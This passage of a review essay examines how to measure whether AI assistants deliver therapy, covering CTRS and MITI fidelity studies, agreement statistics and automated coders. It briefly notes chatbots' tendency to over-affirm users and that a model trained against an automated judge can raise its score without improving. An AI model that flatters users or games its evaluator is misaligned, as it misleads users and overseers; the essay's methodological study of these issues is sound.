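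The chatbot outscored the humans on general skills such as empathy and collaboration but struggled with specific ones, including identifying key beliefs, guiding discovery and fitting the strategy to the student. Herbener told Dolan that assessments may need new methods to allow for chatbots' tendency to affirm users too much, since challenging a client's beliefs is often important for change. The raters knew they were scoring an AI, and they applied a scale meant for recordings to text alone. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result, in which Limbic's purpose-built agents outscored licensed therapists.

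### Models that beat a psychiatrist on the MITI

On the MITI, some models have scored well above a human expert. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, tested ten models, all since superseded, on 96 written dialogues about alcohol or tobacco. A psychiatrist had rewritten the therapist's lines to follow motivational interviewing as closely as possible. They then tested the three best models on transcripts of 34 real sessions between an addiction psychiatrist and patients at an Indian hospital.

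The client's words stayed fixed throughout, as when Baldo and colleagues had models continue human sessions, so no client ever answered a model's reply.

Eight of the ten models scored at least "fair" on all four main measures in the written dialogues. They did worst on the ratio of reflections to questions, where only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 had medians above 2. In the real sessions, the models scored well above the psychiatrist. At least 96% of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's. The models made between 2.8 and 8.7 reflections per question, compared with the psychiatrist's 1.2. On a combined ranking that also penalised long replies, Gemini came first in 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7.

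The psychiatrist's 39% falls just short of "fair", which is surprising for a specialist. Jha and colleagues suggest that the models' lead may be a measurement artefact. In a live session, "yeah" may be the most natural and helpful response, but it receives no code, while a complex reflection there would raise the score. The psychiatrist's median turn was 7 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 27 to about 46.

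Longer turns also score higher because the volley rule counts a turn as complex if it contains at least one complex reflection. If each reflection independently has a 39% chance of being complex, a turn with three reflections has a 77% chance of counting as complex, compared with 39% for a turn with one, even though the individual reflections are no better.

The instructions probably mattered more. Jha and colleagues refined a long prompt that described the method and included the instruction that reflections "should add something to the discussion", which is close to the manual's definition of a complex reflection. The prompt also included a warning against asking questions for the sake of it, and following that warning would raise the ratio of reflections to questions. The benchmark therefore shows that models can follow a detailed description of what raters reward, but it is much weaker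 evidence of what they do without one.

Other studies cited by Jha and colleagues support this reading. Oster and colleagues gave GPT-4o a simpler prompt and had it hold 45-minute conversations with human actors. It scored 2.5 on the technical rating and 2.7 on the relational one, both below fair. Hu and colleagues also kept the client's side fixed, but their three Chinese models used complex reflections only 24% to 31% of the time. The studies differ in models and languages as well as prompts, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the prompt alone.

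*Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* (Teferra, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *JAMA Network Open*) compares model responses with those of human therapists. A model can match a therapist without being faithful to the method, because the therapist may have strayed from it. For example, a model with the same complex reflection rate as Jha and colleagues' psychiatrist would match an expert but fall below the MITI's "fair" threshold.

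### Bad therapy or no therapy

When a trained therapist scores 20 on the CTRS, a supervisor can reasonably conclude that the session was poor CBT. The same score for a general-purpose assistant could mean either that it attempted CBT and did it badly or that it did something else well, such as comforting a widower or explaining a letter from the bank. The assistant would lose points for setting no agenda and giving no homework, though neither user wanted them. With zeros on those two items, it would need an average of about 4.4 on the other nine to reach 40.

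The TherapyGym dialogue in which a warm therapist sets no agenda can be read either as a CBT session with a serious fault or as a kind conversation with no fault.

Moyers and colleagues recognise this problem even among clinicians. They warn that the MITI is of limited value when a clinician doesn't want to steer the client towards a particular goal, because the session can score low even if that was the right choice. They add that a highly empathic and clinically appropriate conversation can score low for encouraging change talk. The sleepless woman has no agreed goal, and "worry less" would not qualify because the MITI needs a goal that is a behaviour.

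A fault by one treatment's standards can also be a merit by another's. If the assistant asks the woman to list the evidence for and against "I always ruin it", a rater using the MITI would probably code this as unrequested persuasion. On the CTRS it is a recognised technique, though clumsily timed here. A researcher who doesn't know which treatment the assistant was attempting, or whether it was attempting any, has no principled way to choose a scale. Using several scales and keeping the best score would make more conversations look like therapy, because each would have more chances to score well.

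Middling scores can mislead too. A rater might ignore the manual's advice and apply the MITI to a chat about a jammed printer. The user never talks about changing, and the assistant never encourages it, so the first technical rating is 1. The user never argues against changing either. Moyers and colleagues allow a high rating in that case, giving the clinician the benefit of the doubt, so the other technical rating could be 5. The average would then be 3, which counts as "fair" technical skill in motivational interviewing, even though the conversation involved no counselling. The relational score, which is the other half of the global assessment, would probably be low.

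The manual prevents this mistake by requiring someone to tell raters the client's change goal before they begin. But whoever supplies the goal has already decided that the conversation is meant to change somebody's behaviour. The CTRS likewise has no score for "this is not CBT", only low scores for CBT done badly or left undone. Researchers who use a fidelity scale therefore assume that the conversation is therapy. They can use the scale to grade conversations they have identified as therapy in some other way, for example from therapy's defining acts and the user's response to them, but not to find those conversations.

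### High scores without instructions

High scores need not be ambiguous, even though low ones may be. Suppose an assistant with no instruction to do therapy regularly scored above 40 on the CTRS when users brought it their worries. To score that high, it would have to set an agenda, find the belief behind the distress, test it and agree on homework, all in one conversation. People rarely do all that by accident. The assistant's maker could still deny any therapeutic purpose, but could not easily deny that the conversation followed the course of a CBT session.

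I think the reply succeeds, provided that raters look beyond the total.

A good maths tutor also sets an agenda, asks for feedback, understands the pupil, gets on with her, works collaboratively, keeps a sensible pace, guides her to her own discoveries and gives homework. If a rater applied those eight items literally and gave the tutor 5 on each, the scores would add up to 40 even though no therapy took place. The three remaining items, on key thoughts, strategy for change and CBT techniques, distinguish the therapist from the tutor. Herbener and colleagues' chatbot was strongest on general skills, many of which a tutor shares, so a high total from an uninstructed assistant would need checking item by item.

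None of the fidelity studies described here ran this test. Herbener and colleagues configured their chatbot for CBT, and Jha and colleagues told every model to practise motivational interviewing. *Fine-Tuning Open-Weight Language Models to Deliver Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (2024) used a modified CTRS to compare models trained on artificial CBT transcripts with their ordinary versions, but the ordinary versions also played the therapist. *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2026) compared models with and without access to CBT guidelines, but the models had to emulate a therapist in both conditions.

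Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing*, came closer to measuring default behaviour by comparing GPT-4 before and after they gave it a tailored prompt. The prompt reduced inappropriate advice by about a quarter of a standard deviation and increased reflections. But even the earlier conversations were motivational interviewing sessions, so we can't tell from them what GPT-4 would have done for someone who simply mentioned drinking too much. Chu and colleagues recorded a model's near-default behaviour with real people, but they sorted its replies into types and did not score fidelity.

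The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could have people bring the same kinds of worry to one assistant, instructed to deliver CBT in one condition and given no instruction in the other. Raters who did not know the condition would score both sets of conversations on the CTRS, mixed with conversations led by tutors and friends. If the uninstructed assistant scored like the tutors on the three distinctive items, its high scores on the other items would not be evidence that it was delivering therapy.

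## How reliable automated coding is

Human raters could score the experiment just described, but not a log of a million conversations. For that, researchers need an automated coder and a measure of how closely its codes match what trained people would assign. The usual measure is an agreement figure, which is easy to misread. A coder that finds only half of the challenges in a set of transcripts can still agree with a human rater on nine turns out of ten.

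### Measuring agreement

Suppose a human rater and an automated coder read the same 100 assistant turns and mark every turn that challenges a belief. Each marks 10 turns, and they have 5 in common. They also agree that 85 turns contain no challenge, so they agree on 90 of the 100.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for categories, corrects for it:

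κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, here 0.90. P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. The chance that both mark a given turn is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so P<sub>e</sub> is 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

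Now suppose they mark questions, which are much more common. Each marks 50 turns, and they have 45 in common. They again agree on 90 turns, but P<sub>e</sub> is only 0.50, so kappa is 0.80.

The statistician Kilem Gwet devised another measure, AC1, because kappa can be low even when raters rarely disagree, if nearly everything falls into one category. AC1 uses the same formula with a different chance term. For two categories it is:

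P<sub>e</sub> = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the average of the two raters' shares of marked turns. (With K categories, P<sub>e</sub> is the sum of π(1 − π) across them, divided by K − 1.) For the challenges, π is 0.10 and P<sub>e</sub> is 0.18, so AC1 is 0.72 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.88. For the questions, AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa.

| | Each marks 10, 5 the same | Each marks 50, 45 the same | Human marks 10, coder marks none |
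|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Human's marks that the coder also made | 50% | 90% | 0% |

The last column is worrying because a coder that never marks a challenge gets a slightly higher AC1 than one that finds half of them. AC1 is a sensible measure of how often two raters disagree about an ordinary turn. But some of the most distinctive therapeutic acts are rare, and for anyone trying to find them, a kappa of 0.44 is a good reason for caution. Researchers can avoid the problem by publishing the counts behind the agreement figure, or at least the share of the human's marks that the coder found.

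Ting and colleagues report a kappa of 0.734 for their automated coder's orientation labels and an AC1 of 0.889 for whether a turn gave nurturant or action-facilitating support. The AC1 is less impressive than it looks because at least 84% of the human counsellors' turns in their corpus were nurturant. On similar material, a coder that labelled every turn nurturant would have an AC1 above 0.8 without finding any action-facilitating turns.

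Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the rare challenges it is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters and can give partial credit when a turn has several labels. If one rater labels a turn as inquiry and shared understanding and another labels it only as inquiry, Baldo and colleagues count that as half a disagreement.

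For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between sessions rather than differences between raters. Some versions also give a lower value when one rater consistently scores higher than the other. If an expert scores three segments 2, 3 and 4 and an automated coder scores them 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.67. A consistent gap like this matters when there is a cut-off, such as 40 on the CTRS, because a coder that scores too high can rank every session correctly and still pass too many.

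### From word counts to prompts

*Scaling up the evaluation of psychotherapy* (Atkins, Steyvers and colleagues, 2014) coded therapy sessions with a topic model, a program that learns which words and short phrases tend to occur together. The researchers trained and tested it on 148 sessions of motivational interviewing about alcohol and drugs. Three part-time human coders had needed three months of training and about nine more months to code those sessions with the MISC.

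The model linked each code to typical phrases, such as "sounds like" for reflections and "what do you" for open questions. Separate topics captured words about the subject matter, such as "birthday" in a study of drinking on 21st birthdays. Given one turn with a certain code and one without, the model ranked the turn with the code higher 72% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It agreed with the human coders more closely on session totals than on single turns, presumably because many of its mistakes cancelled out. The table shows ICCs for three session totals.

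| Session measure | Human coders with each other | Topic model with human coders |
|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Open questions as a share of all questions | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Complex reflections as a share of all reflections | 0.52 | 0.10 |

The model could recognise reflections but could hardly tell simple ones from complex ones. Its estimate of the share of reflections that were complex, one of the main summary scores in motivational interviewing, was therefore nearly useless.

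Later coders used neural networks that interpret each word using the words around it. In *Automated quality assessment of cognitive behavioral therapy sessions*, Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues (2021) used one to predict whether a session would score at least 40 on the CTRS. About three quarters of their 1,018 recorded sessions scored below 40. They measured success by F1, which combines precision (the share of the coder's positive verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds), and averaged it over the two classes. A coder that put every session below 40 would be right 76% of the time but have an average F1 of only 43%.

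Flemotomos and colleagues' best model reached 72.6%, compared with 67.7% for a simple method based on word frequencies. With transcripts alone, the neural network reached at most 65.5%. It beat the simple method only when it also had facts about the session, such as the clinic and how recently the therapist had trained. The human raters usually knew these facts too. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have learned the raters' biases, such as a high opinion of a certain clinic, although the raters agreed well with one another (ICC 0.84). An assistant's log contains no clinic or training date, so this gain would not carry over to an assistant's conversations.

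Researchers can give a large language model the coding manual's definitions in a prompt, without needing thousands of coded examples. In their review, *Automated systems for coding psychotherapeutic discourse*, Latynov and Vlasova conclude that AI can now code therapy talk at a level comparable to humans. This is right for some codes, but agreement between human coders ranges from very good to poor, and matching it is an achievement only for the codes on which humans agree well.

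### Results for recent coders

Some teams still train a model on coded sessions. Jahren, Hammerfald and Schmidt (2025), in *How can AI be used to strengthen the therapeutic alliance in psychotherapy?*, described a version of GPT-4o-mini they had trained to recognise microcounselling skills, small techniques such as affirmations and open questions that help a therapist build rapport. Hammerfald and colleagues later published the work in *Psychotherapy Research*. The model's kappa was 0.65 and its accuracy 74%. It did well on common skills with distinctive wording and struggled with subtle ones that depend on what therapist and client leave unsaid. The reported recall is identical to the accuracy, as happens when common skills count for more in the average. If the team calculated it that way, the model could have missed a rare skill almost every time without lowering the figure much.

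Yim and colleagues used prompts alone to score the Experiencing Scale. In their preferred set-up, OpenAI's o3-mini read the scale's definitions and five scored examples, then rated the other 74 transcripts from the scale's manual. Its ICC with the manual's scores was 0.67 for the mode and 0.71 for the peak, and its scores were off by 0.7 to 0.8 steps on average on the seven-step scale. Both ICCs are below the 0.75 they treat as the minimum for research, and they conclude that the results do not justify replacing human coders.

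*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the study of about 2,000 hours of therapy transcripts, reported higher figures. In the preprint, ICCs with human annotators were 0.81 for rapport, 0.78 for clients' self-disclosure and between 0.60 and 0.75 for the components of empathy. Six models given identical prompts had overall ICCs between 0.71 and 0.80, so the choice of model made only a modest difference.

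The exception was emotion, where GPT-4o-mini scored below 0.50 for fear, anxiety and depression, the feelings that would help show whether a user has brought a real problem to an assistant. The final scores for emotion are higher, between 0.66 and 0.80, presumably because the team switched to another model. The annotators were students who had taken at least two courses in psychology or counselling, and clinicians might have coded differently.

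*TherapyGym* has the most detailed results on fidelity. Two licensed CBT practitioners scored simulated ten-turn therapy dialogues on the 11 CTRS skills, and the researchers compared their scores with those of three models used as automated judges. The table shows how well the practitioners agreed with each other and how closely the best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with scoring examples in its prompt, matched their ranking of the dialogues. The two columns use different measures, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

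| CTRS skill | Practitioners with each other (alpha) | Best judge with practitioners (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Homework | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Feedback | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Collaboration | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Strategy for change | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Agenda | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Understanding | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Key thoughts and behaviours | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.37 | 0.52 |
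| CBT techniques | 0.35 | Not shown |
| Guided discovery | 0.23 | Not shown |

The paper reports that the judge's correlation averaged 0.56 across all 11 skills. But 0.56 is exactly the average of the nine values in the table, so the figure appears to leave out the two skills on which the humans agreed least. On the same nine skills, the practitioners' rankings correlated with each other at about 0.61, so the judge was nearly as close to the humans as they were to each other. This is a respectable result, although the humans' agreement is a modest standard. The original 1986 study of the CTRS found a reliability of 0.59 among human raters.

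The choice of judge mattered much more here than in Chen and colleagues' study. On understanding, o3-mini's scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with the practitioners', and adding examples to its prompt lowered this to −0.13, slightly worse than guessing. The same model was the best of the three on key thoughts and behaviours, at 0.77. Researchers therefore need to test a judge on each skill separately, since a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on another.

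### Which acts coders recognise

Human and automated coders do best with acts that have recognisable wording, such as questions, reflections and homework, and have more trouble when the code depends on how the speaker is using the words. One therapist in Atkins and colleagues' data said "So you are you do have housing now". The topic model classified this as a closed question, but the human coders, who could hear the speaker's tone, marked it as a reflection. Even the word "homework" can mislead a coder that relies on vocabulary. Flemotomos and colleagues quote a session in which it referred to children's schoolwork.

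Rapport had the highest ICC in Chen and colleagues' study even though it is subtle, which seems to contradict this pattern. But raters judged rapport from long stretches of conversation, where there is plenty of evidence and misreading one sentence does little harm. A code for a single turn rests on much less evidence, so one misreading is more likely to make it wrong.

Some behaviors that are distinctive of therapy are also hard to code, which makes therapy harder to detect in an assistant's logs. Challenge was one such behavior in Baldo and colleagues' study. Guided discovery and the use of CBT techniques, which are at the bottom of the CTRS table, are two others.

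A rule that counts a conversation as therapy because of one defining act therefore depends on some of the least reliable codes. A rule based on shares is safer because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many turns, though systematic mistakes remain. The topic model's ICC for complex reflections was 0.10 even over whole sessions, so having more turns did not make its coding reliable.

A better model cannot fully solve this, because there is no clear standard to test it against when two trained clinicians agree at only 0.23. Researchers have to start by revising the manual, either sharpening the definition until humans agree or merging categories that nobody can separate. Pellemans, Salmi and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing*, merged simple and complex reflections and sorted them by whether they encouraged change.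 The drawback is that their coder can no longer calculate the share of complex reflections.

### Easy tests

Ting and colleagues checked their coder's orientation labels on 79 segments that were probably among the clearest, since two humans had already agreed on all of them. If humans agreed on 70% of all segments, and the coder were right on 90% of those but only 50% of the rest, it would score 90% on the agreed segments and 78% on a random sample. The sample was also small for a corpus of 13 datasets in three languages, averaging about six segments per dataset. With 79 segments, the margin of error around a kappa of 0.734 is more than 0.1 in either direction.

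A better test uses a random sample from every dataset and language and keeps the segments on which humans disagree. Researchers can then compare the automated coder with each human separately, as Baldo and colleagues did with their five psychologists. If the coder's labels differ from each person's about as often as the humans' labels differ from one another, its agreement with them is similar to that of another human rater.

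A test also becomes easier if researchers adjust the prompt to the material they will test on. Yim and colleagues took the transcripts that GPT-4o had rated least accurately, added them to the prompt as examples and left them out of the next test. The examples gave the model useful guidance, but leaving them out removed the hardest cases from the test. With seven such examples, GPT-4o's ICC for the mode was 0.77. When the researchers later compared models using a fixed set of seven examples, it was 0.57. They attribute the drop partly to how they had chosen the examples, and also mention changes to ChatGPT between the tests and random variation between runs.

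They chose the examples for o3-mini in a similar way, so its scores of 0.67 and 0.71 may also be slightly too high. Without examples, and tested on all 79 transcripts, o3-mini scored 0.65 and 0.64. These scores are safer to rely on and not much lower. Even they may be too high, because the transcripts come from a published manual that could have been in the model's training data, in which case o3-mini may have partly reproduced memorized answers.

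Chen and colleagues also refined their prompts by comparing variants with human annotations. An agreement figure is too optimistic if it is calculated from the same annotations used to refine the prompt. Researchers can avoid this by finishing the prompt first and then testing it once on conversations they did not use to develop it, preferably ones that have never been published. Pellemans and colleagues note that few earlier studies of motivational interviewing had used a separate test set.

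How researchers split off the test set also matters. Pellemans and colleagues set aside a tenth of their messages, but apparently split the data by message rather than by conversation. Parts of one chat could then appear in both the training and test sets, and the model's results could benefit from a counsellor's favourite phrases it had already been trained on. Flemotomos and colleagues avoided this by keeping all of a therapist's sessions in the same set.

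### Consistent mistakes

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so careful researchers run them several times. Baldo and colleagues' coder labels each turn five times and keeps the majority label, and Chen and colleagues averaged three runs. This reduces random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. For example, a coder that labels every sentence that ends in a question mark as inquiry will miss the challenge in "What evidence supports that idea?" on every run.

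*Artificial Authority*, a review of language models as judges in healthcare, describes a study by Li and colleagues in which four models rated the working alliance in 859 text-based counselling sessions. GLM-4 and Claude-3 were moderately to highly consistent with themselves. But the best correlation with human experts was only about 0.50, which GPT-4 achieved with detailed guidelines and instructions to cite evidence. At that level, the model's ratings account for about a quarter of the variation in the experts' ratings.

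Studies should therefore report an automated coder's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with humans. They should also check whether its coding stays consistent over time. Yim and colleagues used the ChatGPT app, where the company can change the model's behaviour without notice. A team that codes a log over many months should use a fixed version of a model, or one that it runs on its own computers, and have it recode the same reference conversations at intervals. This would reveal the automated equivalent of observer drift.

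### Models judging models

The model that codes an assistant's conversations may be the same model as the assistant or closely related to it. In *TherapyGym*, seven models played the therapist, including all three candidate judges. One of these judges, o3-mini, also played every patient. A model might favour replies that resemble its own, and a correlation calculated over all seven therapists would not reveal this.

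Family resemblance is not the only possible bias. The *TherapyGym* researchers also had humans and the automated judge score Qwen3-4B, a small model from a different developer than any of the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the humans gave it an average of 0.15 and the judge 0.16, which looks like near-perfect agreement. The scores for individual skills tell a different story:

| Skill | Humans | Automated judge |
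|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Understanding | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Pacing | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Feedback | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The judge scored warmth too high and structure too low, and the errors cancelled out in the average. The gap on interpersonal effectiveness was 1.2 points on the 0-to-6 CTRS scale. If other judges tend to make the same errors, this is a serious problem for measuring assistants, which tend to be warm and loosely structured.

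The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B to raise its score from the judge. This is a hard test of the judge, because a model can learn to score higher without getting better. The judge's average rating rose to 0.59 and the humans' to 0.57, so people also saw most of the improvement. The judge still rated the model's warmth about 0.1 higher than the humans did.

Using a coding model from a developer whose models produced none of the conversations removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Baldo and colleagues did this by using a DeepSeek model to code text from Anthropic, OpenAI and GLM models. Researchers should also report the coding model's agreement with human raters separately for each skill and for each model that wrote the text. The raters should not know which system's text they are reading.

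### From spoken sessions to chat

Researchers trained or tested most of these coders on speech. Typed conversations are easier to code in some ways. The software that transcribed Flemotomos and colleagues' sessions got about 46% of the words wrong, counting fillers such as "um", whereas a chat log has no transcription errors. A chat log also gives human raters and automated coders the same evidence, since neither can hear a tone of voice.

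Pellemans and colleagues show that chat can be coded about as reliably as speech. They used 253 conversations from a Dutch suicide prevention helpline, containing almost 24,000 messages. A neural network trained on most of these messages reached a kappa of 0.69 for counsellors' messages, using 17 categories, and 0.55 for clients' messages. The lower figure for clients is a concern for any method that relies on whether the user takes up a therapeutic act. Because the network was trained on chats from the same helpline, the study does not show how a coder developed on spoken sessions would perform on these chats.

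Conversations with an assistant differ from the ones in these studies in format and, even more, in subject matter. The helpline's counsellors sent about 48 messages per conversation, while an assistant may combine several acts in one reply. All of these studies tested their coders on therapy, counselling or emotional support, so none measured how often a coder wrongly finds a therapeutic act in a conversation about something unrelated, such as a printer. If most conversations in a log are of that kind, even a low rate of false alarms could distort an estimate of how common therapy is.

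Researchers should test an automated coder on the kind of log it will be used for, with clinicians coding a sample that includes plenty of ordinary tasks. This takes a lot of reading when the act being coded is rare. Researchers need roughly 100 real challenges to estimate, within about ten percentage points, the share that the coder finds. If 1% of turns contain a challenge, they would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen turns. To reduce the work, clinicians can read a large sample of the turns the coder flagged and a smaller random sample of the rest, which is needed to find challenges the coder missed. Researchers then weight the results to match the whole log.

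## Whether the scores measure therapy

Construct validity is how well a score measures what it is supposed to measure. A spelling test sold as an intelligence test could give very consistent results while measuring only spelling. Similarly, an automated coder could match trained raters on every turn and still not measure therapy, because the raters themselves might be responding to something else, such as warmth or fluent writing.

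Agreement among AI raters is especially weak evidence that their scores measure therapy. In *Stable Personas* (2026), three AI models rated signs of ADHD in text from simulated people and agreed closely (ICC 0.90). The paper warns that this does not establish construct validity, since the models may share biases. Five psychologists also rated written accounts, and their average ratings closely matched the models' (ICC 0.95). That makes a bias specific to AI models less likely, but psychologists and models could still share a bias.

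Researchers usually test construct validity in four ways. Convergent validity means that a score agrees with other measures of the same thing. Known-groups validity means that it differs between groups that ought to differ, such as sessions of two different treatments. Discriminant validity means that it does not merely track a different quality, such as how upset the client sounds. Predictive validity means that it predicts the outcomes it should, usually recovery. A score can pass one of these tests without being valid. For example, the number of tissues a client uses would probably distinguish therapy sessions from budget meetings without measuring therapy.

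### Agreement with other measures

Even in human therapy, measures with the same name can differ in how well they predict outcome. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, found that empathy ratings by clients, observers and therapists predicted outcome better than measures of empathic accuracy, which test how correctly a therapist reads a client. Measures with different names can also overlap. According to the meta-analysis *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy*, these three qualities may be hard to tell apart when the same person rates all of them. A client who likes her therapist may rate all three highly.

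In a *Nature Medicine* study of Limbic's AI therapists, Rollwage and colleagues had 227 people take part in live, unscripted sessions. Each person talked to an ordinary language model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), one of those models with Limbic's "clinical reasoning layer" added, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians scored the transcripts on the CTRS without knowing which group they came from. The models with the layer scored 43% higher than those without it, and also higher than the human therapists.

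Users' ratings, however, did not differ significantly between AI and human sessions. The study may have been too small to detect a difference, or the clinicians may have rewarded things that users hardly notice, such as a clear agenda. If users don't share the clinicians' view, the CTRS can still be a good measure of competence in CBT, but a high score is poor evidence that the user felt well cared for.

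In the preprint of *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, by Chen and colleagues, automated and human ratings of empathy agreed least on emotional reactions and reflection. Human raters also agreed least with one another on these two components.

### Telling one treatment from another

Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, ran a careful known-groups test on human therapy for people with psychosis. They used a CBT fidelity scale for these patients, with 60 items in ten categories, such as agenda, homework and guided discovery. For each item, a rater decides whether the therapist appropriately did it, appropriately left it out, or should have done it but didn't. The first two score 1 and the last scores 0.

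Pillai and colleagues first compared automated coders with two expert supervisors, who rated 30 sessions between them. On the ten sessions that both supervisors rated, they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71. The researchers chose a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, which agreed with the supervisors at a kappa of 0.46. It scored one category at a time and had to pick out evidence from the transcript before giving each score. A larger model reached 0.50 in its best set-up, but its average scores needed a much bigger correction to match the supervisors'. The 0.46 may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the set-up using the same 30 sessions.

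They then ran the coder on 102 sessions from a separate randomised trial: 57 CBT sessions with 13 people and 45 sessions of supportive contact with 9 people. One therapist delivered both, so differences between therapists cannot explain the results. The CBT sessions scored higher on all five of the CBT-specific skills. The difference was statistically significant for key cognitions, choice of interventions, homework and social skills training, but not for guided discovery, the skill on which the two clinicians in *TherapyGym* agreed least.

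A second check used the treatment manual, which schedules social skills training for weeks 7 and 8. The average score for that skill rose from 1.30 out of 6 in the earlier weeks to 3.22 in those two.

These are good results for a coder that agreed only moderately with humans, and they suggest that many of its errors cancel out across sessions. But they come from 22 people and one therapist, and no expert rated the trial sessions, so the coder's accuracy in those sessions is unknown.

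As with the CTRS, someone has to decide what the conversation is supposed to be before the score means much. A therapist giving supportive contact is not supposed to set CBT homework, so a coder who took that into account would mark homework as appropriately left out, which scores 1 under the scoring rule. The supportive sessions could score low on homework only because the coder judged them as if they were meant to be CBT.

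Trials of human therapy often skip this kind of check. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* reviewed eight trials that compared treatments for borderline personality disorder. Researchers monitored adherence in six, but only two trials gave clear evidence that the treatments differed in practice.

Other known-groups tests compare good sessions with bad ones. *TherapyGym*'s automated judge separated high-quality from low-quality sessions in a set of 133 clinician-led sessions. The set's size and labels match those of AnnoMI, a public collection of motivational interviewing transcripts. If the set is AnnoMI, the judge's CBT scale distinguished good from bad sessions of a different treatment, which suggests that the scale partly measures general counselling skill.

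*Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment in Motivational Interviewing* (2026) used AI for both sides of the conversation. It prompted models to act as novice, intermediate and expert therapists and had another model score them. Even if the scores separated the three levels perfectly, that would show little about real therapists, because a model told to play a novice may make exactly the mistakes that the scoring form lists.

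### Telling therapy from ordinary help

A score that separates CBT from supportive contact may not separate therapy from ordinary help. Everyone in Pillai and colleagues' trial had a diagnosis, a series of appointments and a professional therapist. Many people would call the supportive sessions therapy too, so a researcher who used the score to find therapy in an assistant's log would probably miss conversations like them.

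Conversations that are not therapy might also score highly. Suppose a careers adviser asks a client to question the belief that nobody will hire him, rehearses an interview with him and asks him to send two applications by Friday. The adviser could score for key cognitions, social skills training and homework, which are three of the four skills that separated the groups. The trial included nobody like this adviser, so it cannot show how the coder would score one.

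Studies of helpers who are not therapists do not settle this either. The friends and partners coded with Stiles's modes and the peer supporters in Ting and colleagues' study were all discussing people's personal troubles, so neither study shows how a scheme would code careers advice or help with a tax form.

Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, tested whether their codes at least measured different things. They divided conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health app, into segments containing six of Ash's replies. They then used an automated coder to identify ten families of therapeutic technique and, for comparison, non-clinical talk such as greetings and logistics.

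Empathic validation appeared in 97.1% of segments, so it barely distinguished one segment from another, and Hull and colleagues left it out when testing for links between techniques and symptoms. The other categories varied more. Cognitive reappraisal, which includes testing beliefs, appeared in 45.5% of segments, and grounding exercises in 5.9%. Grounding occurred with metaphor and imagery about five times as often as expected by chance, but with coaching on what to say to other people only about a sixth as often as expected. These patterns make clinical sense and suggest that the categories do not all measure a single "amount of therapy".

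But Ash's users came for mental health support. If a general-purpose assistant validates people just as readily, the same coder might often find empathic validation even in its conversations about spreadsheets.

A proper test on an assistant's logs would vary the user's distress and the assistant's technique separately:

| | Assistant tests a belief | Assistant gives only practical help |
|---|---|---|
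| **User is distressed** | Weighing the evidence for "I always ruin it" | Correcting a frightened user's tax form |
| **User is not distressed** | Weighing the evidence for free will with a philosophy student | Fixing a printer |

A valid score should be high only for the conversation about "I always ruin it". If the tax form conversation also scores high, the score measures the user's distress, and if the philosophy conversation does, it measures the technique regardless of subject. Suppose a coder flags 80% of the belief-testing conversations with distressed users and 60% of the tax ones. The coder would find most of the therapy, but a count of flagged conversations would include a lot of tax help as therapy.

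The conversations in the four groups should be similar in length, and clinicians should judge them without seeing the scores, as they would when setting a cut-off. If researchers added typed conversations led by teachers and doctors, with job titles removed, they could report how often each kind of ordinary help is wrongly scored as therapy.

### Scores and recovery in human therapy

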